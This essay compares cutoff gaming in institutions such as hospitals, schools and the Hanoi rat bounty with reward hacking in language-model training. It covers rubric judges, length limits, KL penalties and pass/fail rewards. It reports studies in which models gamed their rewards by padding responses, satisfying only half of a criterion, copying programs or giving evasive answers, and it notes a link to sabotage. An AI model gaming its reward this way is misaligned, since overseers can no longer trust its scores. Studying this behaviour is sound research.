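Some developers cap a reward model's score so that raising it past the cap earns nothing extra. If the cap is 5, responses that score 5 and 9 earn the same reward, which creates a kink at 5. Others use an S-shaped curve that flattens gradually. With the curve 1/(1 + e^−r), raising a score from 0 to 1 earns about 20 times as much as raising it from 4 to 5.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower ceiling on the reward substantially reduced gaming. But a reward curve that started slowly and then levelled off abruptly was followed by gaming later in training, so a ceiling is not enough on its own. A ceiling should stop proxy scores from climbing much further, but it need not produce a narrow spike there, since a model loses nothing by overshooting.

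A rubric is a list of pass/fail criteria. For a medical question, these might include naming the likely cause and saying when to see a doctor. An AI judge checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. With ten equally weighted criteria, the reward rises in steps of 0.1. The total has no special cutoff, so a graph of total scores is unlikely to reveal gaming. Gaming is more likely to show up within single criteria, where a response can do just enough for the judge to accept it.

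In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the decisions of the AI judge that supplied the training reward with those of three stronger models. When a weak judge graded answers to medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response with only one.

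A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics left things out. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. This is the multitask problem again, and it would remain even if the judge never made a mistake.

Rubric rewards also produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical questions and had a weaker and a stronger judge score its answers to a separate set. The stronger judge's score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the stronger judge had only been stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have been lower but would have kept rising too. Each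 part of this reward was pass/fail, so overoptimisation evidently does not require a smooth reward model.

Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. On science questions, the largest model's gold score still fell from its peak, but by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5.

### Length limits

Length limits, which come in several forms, are the closest thing in model training to the four-hour target. Developers set them because long answers take more computing, and measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

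*INTELLECT-2* (2025) subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between a response's length and a target. The reward has a kink at the target because an extra token reduces the penalty below it and increases the penalty above it. *BudgetThinker* (2025) also penalises distance from a target, but more steeply for responses that are too long.

The formula in *HMPO* (2026) combines a cap, a slope and a step. A correct answer of n tokens, with a budget of b tokens, earns

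min(1, cos(πn/2b) + λ) if n < b, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the budget b is 1,000 tokens and λ is 0.2. A correct answer earns the full reward of 1 up to about 410 tokens, 0.51 at 800 tokens, 0.20 at 999, and nothing at 1,000. The drop at 1,000 is a notch of height λ. If λ were zero, the reward would fall gradually to zero without a jump. The budget adapts during training, so a researcher looking for bunching would have to measure each response against its own budget.

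If a model could control its length exactly, its finished responses should gather just under a notch or around a kink at a target. One search for published graphs of individual response lengths near such limits found none. The available studies report averages. In *LACONIC* (2026), the average length dropped below budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and then stayed near them. Most responses may have been close to the budget, but an average of 1,000 tokens could also come from equal numbers of 500-token and 1,500-token responses.

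Average response length does not always settle near the limit either. *DLER* (2025) describes training with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens in which the average levelled off at about 2,000, because easy problems with short answers dominated the learning signal. When the signal was more balanced, responses became shorter at first and then grew to use the full budget.

A graph of response lengths could also contain a spike that has nothing to do with the reward, because software that stops responses at a maximum length puts every unfinished response at exactly that length. When Chakma and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, the software cut off 9.6% of them, compared with 3.2% at a limit of 5,120 tokens. Most of these unfinished responses would fail a check for a final answer. To look for bunching, a researcher would have to leave them out and compare the lengths of finished responses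 from two otherwise identical training runs, one with the length reward and one without.

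## Comparing an institution with a training run

A bunching graph shows many cases from one period, arranged by their distance from a cutoff. An overoptimisation curve shows one model's average result as training goes on. Deriving either one from the other requires more data.

Average scores from a training run don't show whether responses bunch at a particular score. Suppose a model's average proxy score rises from 50 to 65 during training, while its gold score rises to 56 and then falls to 52. The final responses could all have a proxy score of exactly 65, or their scores could be spread between 40 and 90. The spike in English emergency waits does show bunching, but it cannot show whether heavier fines would have saved more patients or fewer, because that requires death rates at several levels of fine. England's 2015 change to the fines would not settle this, because it changed both the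 fine per patient and the range of performance in which hospitals paid it.

A developer can draw both graphs by saving the proxy score and the gold score of every response at each stage of training. Equivalent data rarely exist for hospitals, because governments do not raise fines in small steps while everything else stays the same.

### What has to match

Before comparing an institution with a training run, a researcher can check four things in order and stop at the first serious mismatch.

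1. The reward schedule. Compare a step with a step, or a smooth reward with a smooth reward.
2. The unit observed. Decide what in the training run corresponds to a patient, a pupil or a company.
3. Control over the result. Ask whether each side can set the result exactly or only make a good one more likely.
4. The outside measure. Find a trusted measure of the real aim on both sides.

The comparison between emergency waits and training with a reward model learned from human preferences fails because their reward schedules differ. The fine for hospitals took effect abruptly at four hours, whereas a model being trained earns slightly less for a response that the reward model scores slightly lower. The lack of a spike in the trained model's scores is therefore no evidence that it games its reward less than hospitals do.

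A better comparison for the reward model is the rat bounty in colonial Hanoi, described in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023). In 1902, French officials paid residents one cent per rat tail. People delivered thousands, but rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, they released the rats and the population surged. Because each tail earned the same amount, a graph of tails per person would probably have had no spike, despite the extreme gaming.

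Proficiency counts and pass/fail training both reward a pass and nothing beyond it. But an American school also had to reach a required percentage of passes, so a school far below that percentage did not benefit from a small improvement. Developers usually just average a model's passes, so a small increase in passes still raises its reward.

In a training run, a pupil corresponds to a problem rather than a single answer, because a pupil has some chance of passing and a problem has a pass rate over many attempts. Teachers and training can both make a pass more likely without guaranteeing it.

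But a teacher who spends an hour with one pupil has an hour less for the others, while an update from one problem changes the model that attempts every other problem. The model may therefore get better even at problems that produce no learning signal, as it apparently did on some of those in Chakma and colleagues' study.

The comparison may fail when the check used in training is accurate. In Houston, the gains of pupils near the mark did not carry over to a second test. If a program checks a mathematical answer correctly, an outside measure may show no such gap. *What Broke & Why* describes pass/fail rewards as fine for such tasks, provided the model already succeeds sometimes. The comparison with schools is more useful when the check is weak, for example when a model can pass a set of software tests without writing a program that works.

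Even a gold reward can miss a decline in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that heavy training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid without any measurable reward hacking.

### A cutoff without a cost of effort

In the school model, the cost of effort limits how far a cutoff can move a score. The nearest equivalent in training is a penalty for departing from the starting model. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. With that objective, the best policy is

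π(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, with β = 0.5, training multiplies the probability of each passing response relative to each failing one by e², or about 7.4. If the starting scores are bell-shaped, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a cutoff at 60 raises the average to 57.7. The table compares this with a smooth reward that raises the average by the same amount.

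| Score | Before training | Cutoff at 60 | Smooth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 40 to 50 | 34% | 17% | 18% |
| 50 to 60 | 34% | 17% | 37% |
| 60 to 70 | 14% | 50% | 30% |
| Above 70 | 2% | 8% | 11% |

The distribution of scores jumps at 60 but has no gap just below it. Half the responses now score between 60 and 70, which looks like bunching, but scores above 70 have become more common in the same proportion, and a score of 59 has become no rarer, proportionally, than a score of 30.

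The standard bunching method would give the wrong answer here, because it assumes that the cutoff doesn't affect cases far from it. In a density test, scores just above 60 would be 7.4 times as common as those just below. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, which is the reward divided by β, a value the developer had already chosen.

Real training can look different because it may stop before reaching the best policy, many developers use no KL penalty, and a model cannot adjust the probability of each response separately.

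### Foresight, audits and shared behaviour

People can respond to a cutoff before anyone has been rewarded for meeting it. English trusts knew about the capital funding on offer in March 2025 and could plan for it. Standard training instead scores responses the model has already produced and makes the successful ones more likely. If no attempt crosses the cutoff, a pass/fail reward of any size has no effect on the model.

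Rare successes can be hard to learn from even when the reward gives partial credit. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found the shortest path through a maze in about two of every 10,000 attempts. With a standard method called RLOO, the model never learned to find shortest paths, even with 256 attempts per maze. It learned to do so with only 16 attempts per maze using the researchers' own method, TailRL, which gives rare high scores more weight. A person who knew that shortest paths earned the most could have aimed for one from the start.

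In a commentary published with the paper by John and colleagues, Jonathan Bartlett objects to treating deliberate choice and natural selection as the same process. A person can choose a step because of where it will lead, but natural selection cannot favour a trait for a use it does not yet have. Bartlett is writing about evolution and markets, but his objection applies fairly well to training. It shows that gaming starts differently in training than in an institution, but not that training produces less of it.

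There is only weak evidence that reasoning before answering narrows this difference. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used a fake reward that counted how many responses contained the word "absolutely", and reports that reasoning models exploited it sooner than other models, though both kinds ended up exploiting it almost fully. The reasoning models may not have shown foresight, because reasoning may simply have changed which words they tried first.

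Audits also work differently. A teacher may leave a score alone for fear of getting caught, whereas a developer usually responds to a failed check by stopping the run or rejecting the model. Chen and colleagues had a rule to stop training if the score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. Such a rule can create its own cutoff. If a developer trains 50 models and picks the one with the highest reward among those whose scores fell by less than 10%, the chosen model may well have a score that fell by 9%.

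In another commentary on John and colleagues' paper, Heather Browning and Walter Veit recommend using several measures that cover different parts of the aim. Their example is animal welfare, where researchers relied so heavily on signs of stress that they long overlooked whether animals had good experiences. Using several measures would make it harder for a model to improve on one while getting worse at everything else, but only if the developer has thought to measure what might get worse.

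The largest difference may be that a model uses the same policy for every case. In New York, the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised varied between departments of the same school, whereas a trick that a model learns on one problem can appear in its answers to very different ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that learning to exploit training rewards may lead to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage. When a trick spreads like this, distance from the cutoff is a poor guide to where the distortion will appear.

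### The same score with and without a cutoff

The best test would use one model and one graded score. A developer would train one copy of the model on the score itself, a second on a pass/fail version, and a third on a pass/fail version with a different cutoff. Each copy would get the same problems and the same number of attempts, and the developer would save every score.

The starting model would serve as a baseline, which economists usually have to estimate. The developer would also compare the copies' gold rewards at equal KL divergence, because a schedule that only slowed learning could otherwise look safer.

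Ramasubramanian and colleagues came closest to the first half of this test. They trained an image model to draw a box around an object, and scored the box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect box scored 1. One version of the model received this score as its reward. Two others received 1 if the score was above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, with the cutoff at 0.5 for one and 0.75 for the other. The training method was equivalent for all three, because TailRL reduces to the pass/fail method when a reward has only two values.

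The researchers report roughly what share of new images scored above 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Subtracting those shares gives the following distribution.

| Overlap score | Smooth reward | Cutoff at 0.5 | Cutoff at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 15% | 48% | 15% |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 24% | 28% | 39% |
| Above 0.9 | 39% | 2% | 24% |

Results clustered in the range just past each cutoff, and the cluster shifted when the cutoff moved. The ranges are too wide to show whether there was a narrow spike.

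All three versions had about 22% of their boxes at or below 0.5, so the extra cases did not come from the failing side. Compared with the smooth reward, the cutoff at 0.5 mainly replaced excellent boxes with adequate ones. In the permit office, the missing cases were on the failing side because the comparison was with no reward. Comparing a cutoff with a smooth reward can instead show improvement that the cutoff did not encourage.

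This loss is a distortion but not gaming, because a box with a higher overlap score is a better box. *What Broke & Why* calls this kind of reward "smooth and unhackable". The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how a cutoff changes the distribution of results but none about whether it makes gaming more or less likely.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for emotional support with a reward model that estimated the probability that each response was better than a reference answer. They used this probability directly as a smooth reward, and also tried a pass/fail version. The chatbot learned to game the smooth reward by writing ever longer responses, and the pass/fail version delayed this.

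Zhang and colleagues think the pass/fail signal is harder to exploit. That is plausible, since a response that already beats the reference gains nothing from further padding. But they measured the delay by the number of training samples, so the pass/fail version may have just changed the model more slowly. Comparing the two versions' gold reward at equal KL divergence would help separate these explanations.

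Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about quality. They compared two rewards. The graded reward was the share of a response's factual claims that a search of web documents supported. The pass/fail reward was 1 if an AI checker found no contradiction with the documents in the response, and 0 otherwise. On the larger of their two models, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with the graded reward and to 37.5% with the pass/fail reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge rates general quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded reward but only to 53.9 with the pass/fail reward.

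The pass/fail reward did better, but the two rewards also checked different things, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. When Chen and colleagues turned the graded reward into a pass/fail one with a cutoff at 0.5, quality still suffered. When they kept the checker from the successful pass/fail reward but had it give a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles the checker favoured. A cutoff evidently helps in some cases, but the result also depends on what the checker looks for and how strict the cutoff is.

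Even the successful version could be gamed. With a weaker KL penalty, the model wrote short, uninformative answers that had few errors because they made few claims.

The pass/fail reward also counted "I don't know" as a pass. On one set of short questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. The model improved by declining to answer, much as the permit office could improve its record by exempting late applications. The researchers wanted the model to admit when it did not know, so in this case the change was a real benefit.

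Chen and colleagues' study and *Echo-N1* both test for gaming, but neither reports how the underlying scores were distributed around the cutoff. A study that used their rewards and the image experiment's design would answer both parts of the question.

### Three readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that people and training methods both move in whichever direction raises the reward fastest. In the broadest account of what the two have in common, John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards "proxy failure" arises when someone rewards or selects on the basis of a proxy and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. This pressure can arise without anyone intending to cheat. It does not always lead to failure, because audits, competition or a close link between proxy and goal can hold it back.

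This account applies to both hospitals and models, but it covers whether a proxy will drift from its goal, not where on a scale the drift will appear. The stronger claim about the steepest reward is hard to reconcile with another experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, who trained a model to rewrite slow computer programs. A program that failed a test earned nothing, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so a program twice as fast earned 2 and a copy of the original earned exactly 1.

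The reward kept rising with speed, yet two standard training methods led the model to copy the original program. A graph of their results would presumably have a large spike at 1, the speed of a safe copy. With TailRL, the same model and reward produced programs averaging 7.7 times the original speed when the researchers took the best of 1,024 attempts. Predicting the result of training therefore requires knowing more than where the reward rises.

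A second reading is that the payment rule determines the shape of the results, so bunching reveals little about whoever is responding. The image experiment supports this, since moving the cutoff moved the results. Discharges from American long-term care hospitals also support it, since they bunched under a payment schedule with a jump but not under daily payment. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) also note in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* that people manipulate their data differently when a formula gives them a continuous score than when it accepts or rejects them.

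But the amount of bunching can vary under the same rule. New York's schools had the same pass marks, yet teachers at some schools raised a much larger share of near-miss scores than teachers at others. In the program-writing experiment, changing the training method changed the results even though the reward stayed the same. Bunching is therefore some evidence about the people or the training method, mainly about how much control they have and how readily they use it.

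The third and most ambitious reading treats bunching as a measure of how costly distortion is, which researchers could use to predict the response to a different reward. Hennessy and Goodhart provide the second step of that argument. In their model, a statistician publishes a formula for predicting some outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. People then manipulate the data that go into the formula, at a cost the statistician already knows.

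Suppose each point on a measure adds 0.5 to a person's predicted score, and shifting the measure by a points reduces their payoff by a²/2. Everyone shifts by half a point, as in the school model with a smooth reward, so every prediction is 0.25 too high. The statistician can correct this by subtracting 0.25 from each prediction. The manipulation then leaves everyone with a lower payoff and benefits nobody.

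The correction depends on knowing the size and form of the manipulation cost. If the cost is half what the statistician assumed, people shift by a full point and predictions are 0.5 too high, so subtracting 0.25 removes only half the error. If the cost depends on the percentage change, people with higher true values shift further, and the statistician has to reduce the weight on the measure instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

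Hennessy and Goodhart do not estimate these costs from bunching. A researcher who did so would have to assume that the people, the form of the costs and the risk of detection are the same under both reward schedules. That assumption could be reasonable for one group of schools whose reward changes slightly.

Those assumptions are much harder to defend when the comparison is between a school and a model. Teachers who manipulate scores spend time and risk punishment, while the nearest equivalent for a model is a penalty that the developer sets. An estimate from New York's exam scores therefore cannot predict how much a smooth reward will change a model's behavior, though an estimate from one training run might help with another that uses the same model, method and penalty.
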